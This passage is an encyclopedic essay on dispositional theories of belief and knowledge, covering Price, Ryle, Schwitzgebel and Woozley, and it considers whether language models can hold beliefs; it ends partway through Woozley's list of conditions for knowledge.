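# Dispositional accounts of belief and knowledge, and their application to AI systems

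## Mental acts, dispositions and language models

On a dispositional account of belief, to believe something is to be disposed to act, speak, reason and perhaps feel in certain ways when the occasion arises. A woman who believes that the last bus leaves at eleven will look at the clock at half past ten, correct a friend who says midnight, and be surprised to see a bus at one. She does not also have to perform an inner act of believing. Some philosophers treat knowledge the same way. Alexander Bain stated an early and rather crude version of the account in the nineteenth century. R. B. Braithwaite, Gilbert Ryle and A. D. Woozley developed or discussed it in twentieth-century Britain, and Eric Schwitzgebel is among its defenders today.

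The dispositional account of belief has a new application in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models answer questions, draw conclusions and carry out tasks in many of the ways a believer would. Researchers dispute how to interpret the computation inside them, and nobody has established that any of it is a thought or a feeling of conviction. If believing is not an inner event, it is an open question whether a system can believe something without any known thoughts or feelings of conviction. The answer depends on what a disposition is and how to tell whether something has one. The older view of belief that the dispositional account displaced is also useful background.

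### Believing as an event

The names used here for the two views come from the Oxford philosopher H. H. Price. In the *Introduction* to his Gifford Lectures of 1960, he called the older one the occurrence analysis. On this view, believing in the primary sense is a mental event that happens at a particular time and that the believer can notice by attending to it. The philosopher's job is to identify this event and distinguish it from considering a proposition (a claim that can be true or false) without taking a position on it.

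David Hume made the best-known attempt to explain how believing an idea differs from merely entertaining it, in the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He imagined two people reading the same book, one as a romance and the other as true history. Both have the same ideas in mind, so he argued that belief cannot be an extra idea that only the second reader has. Price's Gifford Lecture *Hume's Analysis of Belief* covers two more of Hume's reasons for ruling out an extra idea. First, people can combine ideas as they like, so if belief were another idea, they could believe whatever they pleased, which they can't. Second, the only candidate would be the idea of existence, but thinking of a dog is the same as thinking of an existing dog. Hume concluded that belief is a manner of conceiving an idea, which makes it feel livelier, firmer or more solid than an idea the person only entertains. He admitted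 that no word quite captured this feeling, and Price warned against taking him to mean that a believer must have a vivid mental picture.

John Locke and John Henry Newman took the event to be an act, which they called assent. Price reconstructs this act in his Gifford Lecture *Traditional Occurrence Analysis (II)*. A person wonders whether something is so, weighs the evidence for it against the evidence for the alternatives, and finally decides. To assent in this way is to prefer one proposition to the alternatives and to have some degree of confidence in it. Locke thought that assent came in degrees, and Newman denied it. Price suggested that Newman may have been thinking of the preference, which is all or nothing: a motorist at a fork cannot half take the left-hand road, though he can take it with anything from a faint hope to complete conviction.

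People accept many things without any act of assent. John Cook Wilson described someone who comes up behind a stranger in the street and treats him as a friend. In Price's retelling, the stranger's build, coat and hair bring the friend to mind, and the thought that it might be somebody else never arises. The person does not weigh evidence or prefer one alternative to another. On Price's reading, the person is not even confident, but only lacks doubt. People take the liquid in a bath to be water in the same way. If such states are beliefs, as they seem to be, then assent is at most one way to acquire a belief.

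### Believing as a disposition

On the rival view, which Price called the dispositional analysis, a belief is something a person has for a while, like a taste for oysters. Acquiring or losing the taste is an event, but the taste itself is not. We can say that a man is looking anxiously at the clouds at 4.35 p.m., but on this view it makes no sense to say that he is engaged at that moment in believing that it will rain.

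The obvious argument for the dispositional view is that people keep their beliefs while they sleep. In the Gifford Lecture *The Dispositional Analysis*, Price gave the example that he had believed for many years, on the word of his teachers, that Rome was founded in 753 BC, though he was not thinking about it all that time. If believing were always an event, he would have stopped believing it whenever he thought about something else, and he would have lost most of his beliefs every night when he fell asleep.

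Price saw that this does not refute the occurrence analysis. Any plausible version of that analysis must allow that "believe" has a dispositional use, and its defenders did. The two sides disagree about which use is primary. Followers of Hume or Locke take "the sleeper believes something about Rome" to mean that if he considered the proposition, a lively idea or an act of assent would occur in him. They hold that these events are the real believings and that the word applies to the sleeper only derivatively. Dispositionalists hold that there are no events of believing, only the many ways the sleeper's belief may show itself once he is awake, such as in what he says, infers or is surprised by.

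"Fear" can refer to a disposition or a feeling. A man may be afraid of adders even when there are none for miles, which means that he feels fear when he meets one. If the dispositional analysis is right, "believe" refers only to a disposition.

If a standing belief is a readiness to have belief-experiences, a machine incapable of experience has no standing beliefs, however well it answers questions. If "belief" has only a dispositional use, the machine's lack of belief-events does not count against its having beliefs, because people don't have belief-events either. It might still matter whether the machine can feel surprise or doubt. Price counted such feelings among the manifestations of belief, and dispositionalists disagree about whether a believer must be capable of them.

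Price himself favored the dispositional account, but he argued in his third Gifford Lecture on *The Dispositional Analysis* that acts of assent do occur. Someone who consciously draws a conclusion assents to it, and the assent creates a new disposition to use the conclusion as a premise and to be surprised if it turns out false. In his view, the older philosophers had described real events but mistakenly called them beliefs.

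### The conditionals behind a disposition

To call a rubber band elastic is to commit oneself to a set of conditional statements. If someone were to stretch it, it would go back to roughly its old length on release; if someone were to bend it, it would go back to roughly its old shape. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, gives the general pattern, which philosophers know as the simple conditional analysis. In slightly different words:

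> A thing x is disposed at time t to respond with r to a stimulus s if and only if x would respond with r if it were to undergo s at t.

The analysis uses "were" because it needs counterfactual conditionals, which concern what would happen in circumstances that may never arise. Elementary logic has a weaker "if", which makes a conditional true whenever its first half is false, so a crowbar that nobody ever drops would count as fragile. Price compared counterfactual conditionals to causal laws, which also cover cases nobody has seen, except that these conditionals concern a single rubber band.

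Dispositions also hold only for a time. A plum is good to eat for a few days, and sealing wax is sticky for perhaps ten seconds after it leaves the flame, whether or not anyone uses it. Beliefs vary just as widely in how long they last. Archibald, in Price's example, has been a Marxist for forty years, while a motorist on a hot afternoon may believe for a second or two that there is water on the road ahead.

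A single belief involves many conditionals about what the believer would do. In *Dispositions and Occurrences*, Alston (1971) gives the example of a man who believes that a certain plane leaves for Paris at 11.30. If he most wanted to get to Paris and thought this plane was the only way, he would try to board it. If he most wanted to stop all flights to Paris and thought bombs would do it, he would try to plant one on the plane. Both conditionals can be true of him now even if he has neither wish, and the list has no obvious end. In *The Semantics and Ontology of Dispositions*, Mellor (2000) makes a similar point about bravery, which people show in very different ways in warfare, bankruptcy and bereavement. So it would be odd to expect one question or one choice to settle what somebody believes.

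A claim about a disposition covers more than anyone can observe. Someone who stretches a rubber band once sees it spring back, but the claim that it is elastic also covers what would have happened a minute earlier and what would happen at two the next morning with nobody there to try. The evidence for this wider claim is inductive, like the evidence that a car does forty miles to the gallon. Price concluded that "Jones believes that p" is a hypothesis about one individual over a limited period, and that it becomes more precarious the further into the future it extends. Testing that individual is not always necessary, since people can know that an unstretched band is elastic because they have stretched others like it. There are many similar cases to draw on for human beings, but far fewer for a new kind of machine. An observer who relies on evidence about humans to judge the machine assumes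 a similarity that he still has to show.

### Knowing one's own beliefs

According to the occurrence analysis, a person can quickly find out what he believes by considering the proposition and noticing whether he assents to it, and how firmly. Everyone else has to watch his conduct or ask him. Price argued that he loses this advantage if belief is a disposition. He can observe some of the events that manifest his belief, including private ones such as a moment of surprise, but he can't observe the disposition itself by introspection, just as he can't see an object's elasticity by looking at it. He has to learn what he believes by generalising from these events, in the same way that he learns he is timid or quick to blame others.

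That is hard to accept in every case, and Price himself gave a case against it. He believed, on the authority of geologists, that a land bridge once joined Britain to the Continent where the Straits of Dover now are. He had never acted on this belief, yet he had no doubt that he held it. It is not clear what conduct he could have generalised from. He was attacking the version of the analysis on which only deeds count and words hardly matter, and the objection seems to me conclusive against that version, because he had no deeds to consult.

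 On that version he could not have known that he held the belief at all.

A dispositional account that counts speech and private assent among the manifestations of belief has an answer. Price later allowed that attentively considering a proposition and finding oneself assenting to it is "quite strong evidence" that one believes it. The evidence is not conclusive. Someone may believe that he is indispensable to the institution he works for, act accordingly and quickly forget whatever suggests otherwise, yet still answer "No, of course not" when he asks himself whether he believes it. Price was willing to say that such a person holds the belief unconsciously.

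When an ordinary human speaker says "I believe that p", this is good evidence that they believe it, because people who say so usually also have the other dispositions that belief involves. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of such statements, and could reproduce the words without having those other dispositions. Finding out whether they do requires checking for the dispositions themselves.

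### Altered and masked dispositions

The simple conditional analysis is false, or at least too simple. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions*, C. B. Martin found the problem in 1957, but his examples weren't published until 1994. In one, a live wire is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it, but an attached device makes the wire go dead as soon as anything touches it. The wire has the disposition, but the conditional is false because the wire would not conduct if touched. In the other, a reversed device is attached to a dead wire and makes it live when touched, so the conditional is true although the wire lacks the disposition. Martin called the device an electro-fink, and philosophers call dispositions "finkish" if testing for them would remove them.

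Such devices can be as ordinary as a fuse. Lewis used a circuit-breaker to answer an objection about timing. The objection is that if the disposition vanishes at the instant of the test, the case requires instantaneous causation, and if it lasts any longer, the response should still follow. But many responses take time, so a breaker that cuts the current part-way through can prevent an electrocution without acting instantly.

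Masking prevents a disposition from manifesting without removing it. A fragile glass in a well-packed box would survive a blow, but it is still fragile because the packing doesn't change the glass. An antidote masks a poison in much the same way. Dispositions can also be mimicked. The revised version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) retells Lewis's example of a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck. A man who hates styrofoam is within earshot and would tear the dish apart if he heard the sound. Striking the dish would therefore lead to its breaking, even though it has no disposition to break when struck.

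One could add "other things being equal" to the conditional, but this risks making it trivial, since anything would break when dropped unless something prevented it from breaking. Lewis proposed instead that an object has the disposition if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if the object underwent the stimulus and kept B for long enough, the stimulus and B would together cause the response. This gives the right result for the live wire with the device attached, but the wrong one for the packed glass, which keeps its molecular structure when struck and still doesn't break.

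Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple analysis by denying that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck. They say it is disposed to break when struck without packing. A drawback is that two intrinsically identical glasses can then differ in their dispositions because one of them is in a box. Michael Fara replaces conditionals with habitual statements such as "John walks to school", which stays true even though John sometimes drives.

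An account of belief must allow for such exceptions, whichever repair is best. Price imagined a man who believes that coal gas and air form an explosive mixture, but who smells gas in his cellar, panics and strikes a match. Price thought the man had the belief throughout, and that panic kept him from acting on it. He was describing masking, though he didn't use the term. But if every failure to act can be attributed to a mask, no behaviour will ever count against the claim that someone has a belief. We can check that packing masks the glass's fragility because we can see the packing, remove it and strike the glass again. A claim that someone's belief is masked likewise needs independent evidence of the mask, and the expected behaviour once the mask is gone.

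### The underlying basis

Lewis's property B is the causal or underlying basis of the disposition. In glass it is something about the molecular structure, and it explains why the conditionals hold even of a glass that nobody has touched. Things that share a disposition may have different bases for it. David Armstrong argued that every disposition must have a basis in a thing's non-dispositional properties, since otherwise nobody would have reason to think that a rubber band stays elastic while no one is stretching it. Mellor replied, in an exchange that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, that this is only the general problem of induction. People assume that things keep their shape while nobody is looking, and they can reasonably assume the same about dispositions. Whether a disposition can exist without any basis remains unsettled, but the question matters little for brains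 and computers, which plainly have an inner structure that helps explain what they do.

Ryle wrote as though calling something a disposition settled that it was not a happening of any kind. Alston pointed out that this does not follow, because a concept can leave out most of what is true of the thing it picks out. People could identify an electric current by what produced it and the shock it gave without knowing whether it was a stream of particles, and it could still be one. Similarly, one might identify a belief wholly by what the believer would do, and it could still turn out to involve some inner state or process. Mellor reached a related conclusion from the repaired conditionals. Suppose the right conditional for "fragile" is that the thing would break if stressed without ceasing to be fragile. Then "it is still fragile" must be able to state a fact. Ryle hoped to show that there are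 no mental facts for ascriptions of belief to state, but the parallel conditionals for belief cannot show this.

The dispositional analysis therefore lets people ascribe beliefs without knowing what goes on inside the believer, but it gives them no reason to think that nothing goes on there.

### How language models work

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). An automatic procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. After trillions of tokens, the network's predictions reflect many of the facts recorded in the text.

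To produce text, a program runs the network on the text so far, picks the next token according to the probabilities the network outputs, adds it to the end and runs the network again. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers. Conditionals about a model therefore often have to take the form "it would probably say".

The network can draw only on its weights and the material in its context window, a limited span that holds its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has supplied. Earlier conversations have no effect unless a surrounding program saves something from them and puts it back into the window.

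A network trained only to predict text will continue almost any text in almost any voice. Developers therefore train it further, on sample conversations and by rewarding the responses they prefer, until it regularly answers as one character, typically a helpful assistant. This character is the model's persona, and users can often get the same network to present a different one. Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer. This reasoning enters the context window and so can influence the answer, but it may not accurately describe how the network arrived at that answer.

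A program can also treat some of a language model's output as commands to search the web, run code, edit files or send a message, and can return the results to the model's context window for the next step. A system that works this way is called an agent. The proverb that actions speak louder than words applies to language models used this way, because there are conditionals about what the system would do as well as what it would say.

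Each request for output is a call. Between calls, the weights and the transcript remain in storage, and the model computes nothing for that conversation, although the same weights may be serving other users. A model between calls is more like a glass on a shelf than like Price's sleeper, whose brain is active all night. An occurrence theorist would have to look for a model's believings within the calls. For a dispositionalist, a model can have beliefs between calls, just as the glass can be fragile while nothing touches it.

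## Belief as a disposition to act, speak and feel

On the simplest dispositional account, to believe something is to be disposed to act as if it were true. The Cambridge philosopher R. B. Braithwaite developed this account in *The Nature of Believing*, an article of 1932–33. It has problems, and later dispositional accounts are largely attempts to solve them.

### Acting as if it were true

Braithwaite held that someone believes a proposition if he entertains it (has it in mind and understands it) and is disposed to act as if it were true. He made two concessions to the older view of belief as an event. He allowed that a man who has the disposition and is thinking of the proposition can be said to be believing it at that moment. He also allowed that people sometimes have feelings of belief, though he thought they don't when they are completely convinced. Price dropped both concessions in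 his Gifford Lectures to test the theory in its pure form, and he noted that Braithwaite had since changed his mind a good deal. In the pure form, believing something is just being disposed to act as if it were true, provided that one has entertained it at some time.

The proviso is there because of cases like vitamins. For centuries many people ate as if a diet rich in vitamins were good for them, but nobody could believe this before anyone had the concept of a vitamin.

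The theory fits much of what people say about each other's beliefs. If a man says that nobody can do a good day's work without a good night's sleep, but repeatedly plays bridge until half past one before a heavy day, his friends will say he doesn't really believe it. Price applied the same test to himself. He might be quite sure that a friend would return a valuable book, and still write his name and address on the flyleaf before lending it.

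The problem is the phrase "as if it were true". If it means "as someone who believed it would act", the definition is circular. So suppose it means "as if it were in fact true". Price believed that Vladivostok is a large town, and he expected that most of his audience did too. But if Vladivostok had been a tiny village, or had not existed, most of them would have been doing exactly the same things, because the size of the town had no bearing on anything they were trying to do.

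One could say instead that a believer acts on a proposition whenever it is in fact relevant to his purposes. Price's counterexample is a man who firmly believes that toadstools are poisonous. Somebody serves him one at breakfast, and he mistakes it for a mushroom, eats it and becomes very ill. He had wanted to do a good morning's work, so the proposition was highly relevant to his purposes, yet he acted as if it were false. He still believed it but did not realise that it applied to the thing on his plate. To handle this case, the definition has to say that a believer acts on the proposition when he *believes* it to be relevant, which makes it circular again.

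### Ramsey's stock of premises

Price found a solution in the work of F. P. Ramsey, who had also thought of belief as a disposition to act. Price drew from him the view that coming to believe a proposition is like adding it to a stock of premises. The believer is then disposed to use it in working out what to do, usually together with other premises from the stock. Someone who believes that the bus will be crowded gets to the station early, goes by bicycle or finds a lift. The man at breakfast had "toadstools are poisonous" in his stock but not "this is a toadstool", so he did not conclude "let me leave it alone". The definition therefore no longer needs a clause about what the believer thinks is relevant.

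Price saw no circularity in this version, which seems too generous. As Alston's example of the flight to Paris showed, what a belief leads someone to do depends on his other beliefs and his desires, so a definition of the belief has to mention them. Price's man who struck a match in his cellar need not have panicked. Perhaps he wanted to collect the insurance or destroy a house he disliked, in which case he was acting on his belief about coal gas. Or perhaps he did not recognize the smell of gas.

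Roderick Chisholm turned this dependence into a general objection in 1957, and Peter Geach made much the same objection that year in *Mental Acts*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), the objection is that a person who believes it will rain is disposed to take an umbrella only if he also believes that umbrellas keep off the rain and does not want to get wet. A definition that omits these conditions is false of people who like getting wet, but one that includes them uses a belief and a desire to explain a belief. Defining desires first would not help, since what people do about their desires depends on what they believe.

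One reply is to define all the states together. David Lewis showed how to do this in 1972, using a technique that goes back to Ramsey. A toy version for the umbrella might run:

> There are two states, X and Y, such that dark clouds tend to produce X, a recent soaking tends to produce Y, and a person in both states tends to pick up an umbrella.

X takes the place of the belief that it will rain, and Y takes the place of the desire to stay dry, so the definition doesn't use the words "belief" or "desire". A serious definition would need an enormous number of such clauses. It would also usually identify the states by both their causes and their effects, which would make it a functionalist definition. A strictly dispositional account uses only the effects.

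The other reply is to stop trying to translate talk of belief into talk of behaviour. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2002) accepts Chisholm's point but denies that it matters. He wants to know when we can say that a particular person believes a particular thing, and his answer can mention that person's other beliefs. This circularity is a fault only in a theory meant to do without the notion of belief altogether. Philosophers who hoped to show that the mind is wholly physical wanted such a theory, so for them the reply gives up much of the dispositional account's appeal.

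Schwitzgebel's reply is enough for everyday purposes, because we usually know a fair amount about what other people want and believe. It helps less with a machine if nobody has yet established that it has any beliefs or desires. An investigator would have to test hypotheses about its beliefs and desires at the same time, and a wrong guess about one could hide a wrong guess about the other.

### Acts, words and idle beliefs

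People also act as if something were true without believing it. One of Price's teachers at Oxford once bet on a horse because it was called Aristotle. He knew that a horse's name has no bearing on its chances, and he had no opinion about whether it would win. Excluding the bet as not serious would make the definition circular again, because "acting seriously" would have to mean something like "acting in accordance with one's beliefs".

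King Canute's courtiers told him that he ruled the sea. He thought they were wrong, and to show it he sat on his throne as the tide came in and commanded the sea to go back. The tide kept coming in. We could describe him as acting as if the courtiers were right, or as acting as a clever man would who thought they were wrong, so Price concluded that "acting as if" is an ambiguous test of belief. Ramsey's version fits the case better. Canute tried out the courtiers' claim as a supposition, but he planned his demonstration on the premise that the sea would not go back. To see this, though, we need to know how he reasoned as well as what he did.

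It is not obvious whether speaking counts as acting. The proverb that actions speak louder than words is aimed at people who say one thing and do another, so anyone who uses it to defend the theory can hardly count speaking as if p as one more way of acting as if p. Self-deceivers are a greater difficulty than liars, because they tell themselves the same thing they tell everyone else, whereas a liar may tell himself the truth in private. Ryle gave special weight to unstudied talk, in which people say what comes naturally. Price doubted that we could recognise such talk on its own, since more often we decide that a man was speaking naturally because we already know what he believes.

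Price also distinguished expressing a belief from acting on it. A man who takes his umbrella uses the proposition that it will rain as a premise, while a man who remarks that it is going to rain may not be drawing any conclusion from it. This difference matters for a chatbot because it produces little besides words. If only actions counted, even a long and consistent record of its answers would be weak evidence of belief.

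Finally, people never have occasion to act on some of their beliefs, such as Price's belief in the ancient land bridge to the Continent, or most people's belief that there are albatrosses in the South Atlantic. Even when an occasion arises, what people do depends on their interests. Price would have travelled to London for an exhibition of Greco-Buddhist sculpture, because he was interested in the Greeks who lived in India and Bactria after Alexander's invasion. He would not have gone to see fifteenth-century printed books, though he believed just as firmly that printing began in that century. Price thought the acting-as-if theory took too narrow a view of why people have beliefs. People need beliefs to guide their actions, but they also want to know how things are, and belief is the next best thing when knowledge is not available.

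### Ryle's skater

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle avoided many of these problems by treating belief as a tendency to do many different kinds of thing. A doorbell's disposition, by contrast, is "single-track", because it does only one thing when somebody presses it. Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* quotes Ryle's example of a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. The skater tells himself and other people so without hesitation, agrees with those who say the same, objects when someone denies it and draws conclusions from it. He also skates warily, shudders, imagines possible disasters and warns other skaters.

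A person can believe something without having every disposition on a list like this. A man who never goes near the pond can believe that the ice is thin, and show it by arguing with a neighbour who says it is safe. A skater who goes out on the ice to impress his friends may still believe it is thin, and shudder as he skates. But Ryle gives no rule for how much of the list a believer needs. Nor does the list explain why its items go together, and critics who take beliefs to be inner representations regard that as a serious gap.

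Ryle's skater example does not quite fit his reputation as a behaviourist, someone who would replace talk about the mind with talk about observable behaviour. The skater imagines disasters, which a person can do without anyone else noticing. Elsewhere in the book Ryle mentions silent conversations with oneself and tunes running in one's head. In a 1950 review, Stuart Hampshire found an "ambiguity of purpose" on this point. Schwitzgebel, with what he admits is some optimism, counts Ryle as a wavering early supporter of the view that believing something includes being disposed to have certain inner experiences.

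### Surprise, confidence and inference

Price readily included inner experiences among the ways a belief shows itself. His Gifford Lecture *Another Version of the Dispositional Analysis* begins with a point the acting-as-if theorists could easily have accepted, that doing nothing can also show what someone believes. A passenger who has left the map unopened on his knees for twenty minutes believes that the car is on the right road. Hope and fear reveal beliefs too. A man who hopes that it will rain must think that rain is possible but not certain, and that it would be a good thing. A schoolboy who fears that the headmaster will send for him stops fearing this when the summons arrives, because he is now sure of it, and fears the interview instead.

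Price gave the most weight to surprise, which we feel when something we believed turns out to be false. He thought it was about the strongest evidence there can be that a person held the belief. The degree of surprise also indicates how firmly they held it. Someone who sees a light in a colleague's rooms will be a little surprised if he merely suspected that the colleague had gone away for the weekend, and greatly surprised if he was nearly sure. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce had already connected surprise with belief. In a passage quoted by Engel (2005), he described belief as a mostly unconscious habit of mind, perfectly content with itself until a surprise begins to break it up.

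It is more doubtful that confidence is a feeling. William Kneale had argued that it isn't, because we do not "sweat with any feeling of supreme intensity" when we realise that two and two make four. He took "feeling confident" to mean only that we have no serious doubts. Price replied that less doubt does not amount to more belief. He doubted that anyone would visit Neptune, and doubted still more that anyone would visit Sirius, but he believed neither. He concluded that a believer must have something that counteracts doubt, which he called confidence. In a person who is completely sure, he thought, confidence resembles feeling calm, which is more than not feeling upset, though it is not an emotion. His Neptune example shows that belief is more than a low level of doubt, but the missing ingredient could be a greater readiness to rely on the proposition rather than a feeling.

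That readiness is the last major item on Price's list. In his Gifford lecture on inference, he said that belief tends to spread from a proposition to its consequences. Suppose that at two o'clock a man says he believes the college quadrangle is square. Two minutes later he walks round it and is not at all surprised to find one side three yards longer than the next. His lack of surprise needs explaining. He may have lost the belief in the meantime, be half asleep, or think that college quadrangles change shape as clouds do.

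What spreads, according to Price, is the whole disposition, including the readiness to be surprised. If the consequence is obvious and certain, the new belief is as firm as the old one. If it is only probable, the belief gets weaker as it spreads, to an extent that depends on how firmly the person believes the premise p and how probable he thinks p makes the conclusion q. Price did not use numbers. If we treat degrees of belief as probabilities, his two factors are the ones multiplied together in the first term of a standard formula:

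> P(q) = P(q given p) × P(p) + P(q given not-p) × P(not-p)

Price suspected that his cat had gone out for the night, and thought that if it had, it might well be in the garden across the road. Suppose he gave a probability of 0.6 to the cat being out, and 0.5 to its being in the garden if it was out. The probability that it was in the garden is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, since a cat that stayed in cannot be there. This agrees with Price's remark that belief this diluted only raises the question whether the cat is there. In other cases the conclusion could be true even if the premise were false, and the probability of that must be added. For example, a brook may be too high to cross in the evening even if the rain stops at lunchtime.

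### Already believing and being ready to believe

Price's claim that nobody believes a proposition he has never entertained looks too strict. Most people have never considered whether there are fewer than ten planets, but they would agree at once if asked. It seems natural to say that they already believed it. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* points out that the same goes for fewer than eleven, fewer than twelve, and so on. By this reasoning, everyone would have infinitely many beliefs about the number of planets.

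In *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994), Robert Audi distinguished a dispositional belief, which a person already has even when not thinking about it, from a disposition to believe, which is a readiness to form a belief when the question comes up. Most adults would tell you within a few seconds that 27 and 46 make 73, but it would be odd to insist that they had all believed it beforehand. They would come to believe it by working it out.

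Someone who thinks beliefs are stored representations can easily explain the difference between already believing that 27 plus 46 is 73 and being able to work it out, since the sum was either stored or not. A dispositionalist has a harder task, because both people will give the right answer when asked, so he has to look at what they do when nobody asks. Suppose a shopkeeper charges 83 for two things marked 27 and 46. A customer who has already added the prices will be surprised and object, while one who hasn't may simply pay. A correct answer is therefore not enough to show that a person, or a question-answering program, held the belief before being asked.

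Surprise also raises a problem for Price's own requirement that a believer must have entertained what he believes. The first European to see a duck-billed platypus was no doubt astonished, but he had probably never considered whether a furry animal could have a beak like a duck's. Price concluded that he had tacitly believed there were no such animals. A two-year-old would not have been surprised, because everything is new to a child. But if Price is right, the man believed something he had never entertained. It would be better to require only that a believer have the concepts needed to entertain it. The man who saw the platypus meets this requirement because he knew what fur and beaks were, but people who ate well before anyone had heard of vitamins still do not, because they had no concept of a vitamin.

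### Matching a stereotype

Because a belief can show itself in many ways, a person may show some signs of it and lack others. Price devoted a Gifford Lecture, *Half-Belief*, to such cases. In one, a man worships with real reverence and contrition on Sundays but hardly ever prays or forgives anyone during the rest of the week. In church he assents to what he hears and shows the signs of a strong belief, so he is neither a hypocrite nor merely unsure. In another, a man avoids walking under ladders but goes straight under one without a qualm if he is late for a train. Price said that people drop a half-belief when circumstances change, but he treated it as a special state alongside belief proper.

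Schwitzgebel built his account around cases of this kind. He starts from the idea of a stereotype, a cluster of properties that people tend to associate with something. The stereotype of a tiger includes stripes and four legs, though a tiger that has lost a leg is still a tiger. A *dispositional* stereotype is a cluster of dispositions. The one for being hot-tempered includes getting angry at small provocations and being slow to cool down after a quarrel. To be hot-tempered is just to fit this stereotype well enough, and Schwitzgebel says that to believe something is likewise just to fit the stereotype for that belief well enough.

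His example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. The stereotype includes three kinds of disposition:

- behavioural dispositions, such as saying that there is beer, or going to the fridge when one wants some;
- phenomenal dispositions, meaning dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprise on finding no beer there;
- cognitive dispositions, such as concluding that there is beer in the house.

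To believe that there is beer in the fridge is to match this stereotype to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects. Someone with all the dispositions has the belief, and someone with none of them lacks it. In between, the more of them she has and the more central they are, the more apt it is to ascribe the belief to her. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Even inward assent is not sufficient, because people sometimes assent to sentences they don't properly understand. How close the match must be depends on why one is asking. Suppose a child revising for a test remembers that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but is unsure whether Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or American natives. A teacher setting a quiz on dates may say that the child believes the Pilgrims landed there in 1620, but someone who wanted to know whether the child understood the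 event would hesitate to say so.

Some failures to match the stereotype for a belief do not count against having it. Joe may keep quiet about his beer because he is stingy, or because speaking would set off a bomb. Schwitzgebel calls such circumstances excusing conditions, and they play much the same role as masks do for other dispositions. He considers whether we could recognise an excused failure by how limited it is. When Joe is being stingy, he will still think to himself that there is beer in the fridge, and he will behave as usual once the thirsty guest has gone. If he denies having beer without meaning to lie and without misunderstanding the question, we should expect him to fail to match the stereotype in other ways too. Schwitzgebel decides that this adds little as a general rule, since it only spells out what people already mean by "other things being equal", and one still has to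 judge how far the failure extends and how much it matters. But it does give us a way to check an excuse, because anyone who says that Joe is only being stingy is committed to a prediction about what Joe will do later.

Some failures have no excuse but still do not show that the belief is absent. In Schwitzgebel's example, Ellen studied Spanish for four years at school. If you ask her whether all Spanish nouns ending in *-a* are feminine, she will cheerfully and sincerely agree. But she has come across words such as *anarquista*, and when she talks about a male anarchist she correctly treats the word as masculine. She would reject the rule if such a word came to mind while she was considering it, but usually none does.

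Ellen is confident of the rule when she states it, and confident of something that conflicts with it when she speaks of the anarchist. Assigning her a belief of strength 0.6, as we might for someone unsure about an election, would misdescribe her on both occasions. We can say that she believes the rule if we want to know which side she would take in a debate about Spanish grammar, but not if we want to know whether she will make embarrassing mistakes when she speaks Spanish. Schwitzgebel thinks that she is in between believing and not believing the rule, and that once we have described what she is disposed to do, say and feel in each situation, nothing remains to discover about what she *really* believes.

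Another natural description of Ellen is that she believes the rule, also believes that *anarquista* can be masculine, and has never connected the two. Schwitzgebel himself lists her case under "unreflective inconsistency". A defender of stored representations could accept that description without appealing to in-between belief. *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (Moore and Botterill, 2023) disputes the claim that such cases give dispositionalism an advantage over representationalism.

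Forgetting is a better example for Schwitzgebel. When he left Berkeley, he could easily recite his old telephone number. Later it took some effort, and by the time he was writing he needed a prompt. He expected that he would later only recognize it in a list, and eventually not even that. It is hard to find two conflicting beliefs here. His confidence also does not fade smoothly, since he may be completely sure of the number with the right prompt and have no idea without it. There seems to be no particular day on which he stops believing that this was his number.

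Schwitzgebel designed his account for human beings. He says it works for them because people who have some of the dispositions in a stereotype usually have many of the others. If we know that someone believes something, we can therefore predict a good deal about what she will do next. If most people's dispositions were as mixed as Ellen's on most topics, the stereotypes would have little use. When a person's dispositions are mixed, he recommends describing which ones she has instead of asking for a yes or no answer about whether she believes.

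## Woozley on knowing without being sure, and knowledge as an ability

Most philosophers hold that anyone who knows something also believes it. If they are right, proof that a person or a machine knows a fact is also proof of belief, so we don't have to check all the ways the belief might show itself. The English philosopher A. D. Woozley (1912–2008) raised a problem for this inference, perhaps without meaning to, by pointing out that candidates in oral examinations often know things they aren't sure of.

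Woozley taught at Oxford, St Andrews and the University of Virginia. Three of his writings matter here. "Dispositions" is a four-page note in the July 1948 issue of the journal *Mind*. *Theory of Knowledge* (1949) is an introductory book whose last chapter is called "Knowing and Believing". He retracted some of the book's claims in a 1953 paper, "Knowing and Not Knowing".

There is limited evidence that Woozley was a dispositionalist about knowledge. Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, cite his 1948 note for its early scepticism about explaining dispositions by simple counterfactual conditionals. That is a view about dispositions in general, which Woozley reached nine years before C. B. Martin thought of the electro-fink. Woozley's 1949 book starts with the question "What is present to my mind when I think?", and he uses "think" there for anything that goes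 on in a conscious mind, including imagining and daydreaming. The sentences about knowledge that later writers quote from him don't mention dispositions either. Ryle classed "know" and "believe" as dispositional words, and Price worked out the dispositional analysis of belief in detail. Woozley contributed a list of conditions for knowledge and then gave a reason to remove one of them.

### The conditions of 1949

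In the opening chapter of *Theory of Knowledge*, Woozley considers a man who looks out of his window and sees people with their umbrellas up, but no falling drops. He would ordinarily say "I think it's raining", because the rain might have stopped without anybody noticing yet. If he saw the drops splashing on the road, he would say "I know". Woozley remarks that people don't say "I know" when there is any room for doubt.

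His full list of conditions comes later in the book, and K. N. Jayatilleke, in *Is the Definition of Knowledge Circular?*, quotes it. To know something, a person must meet all of these:

- what he knows is true;
- he is sure that it is true;
- he has evidence for it;
- he is right about the evidence;
- he is right about how the evidence bears on the conclusion.

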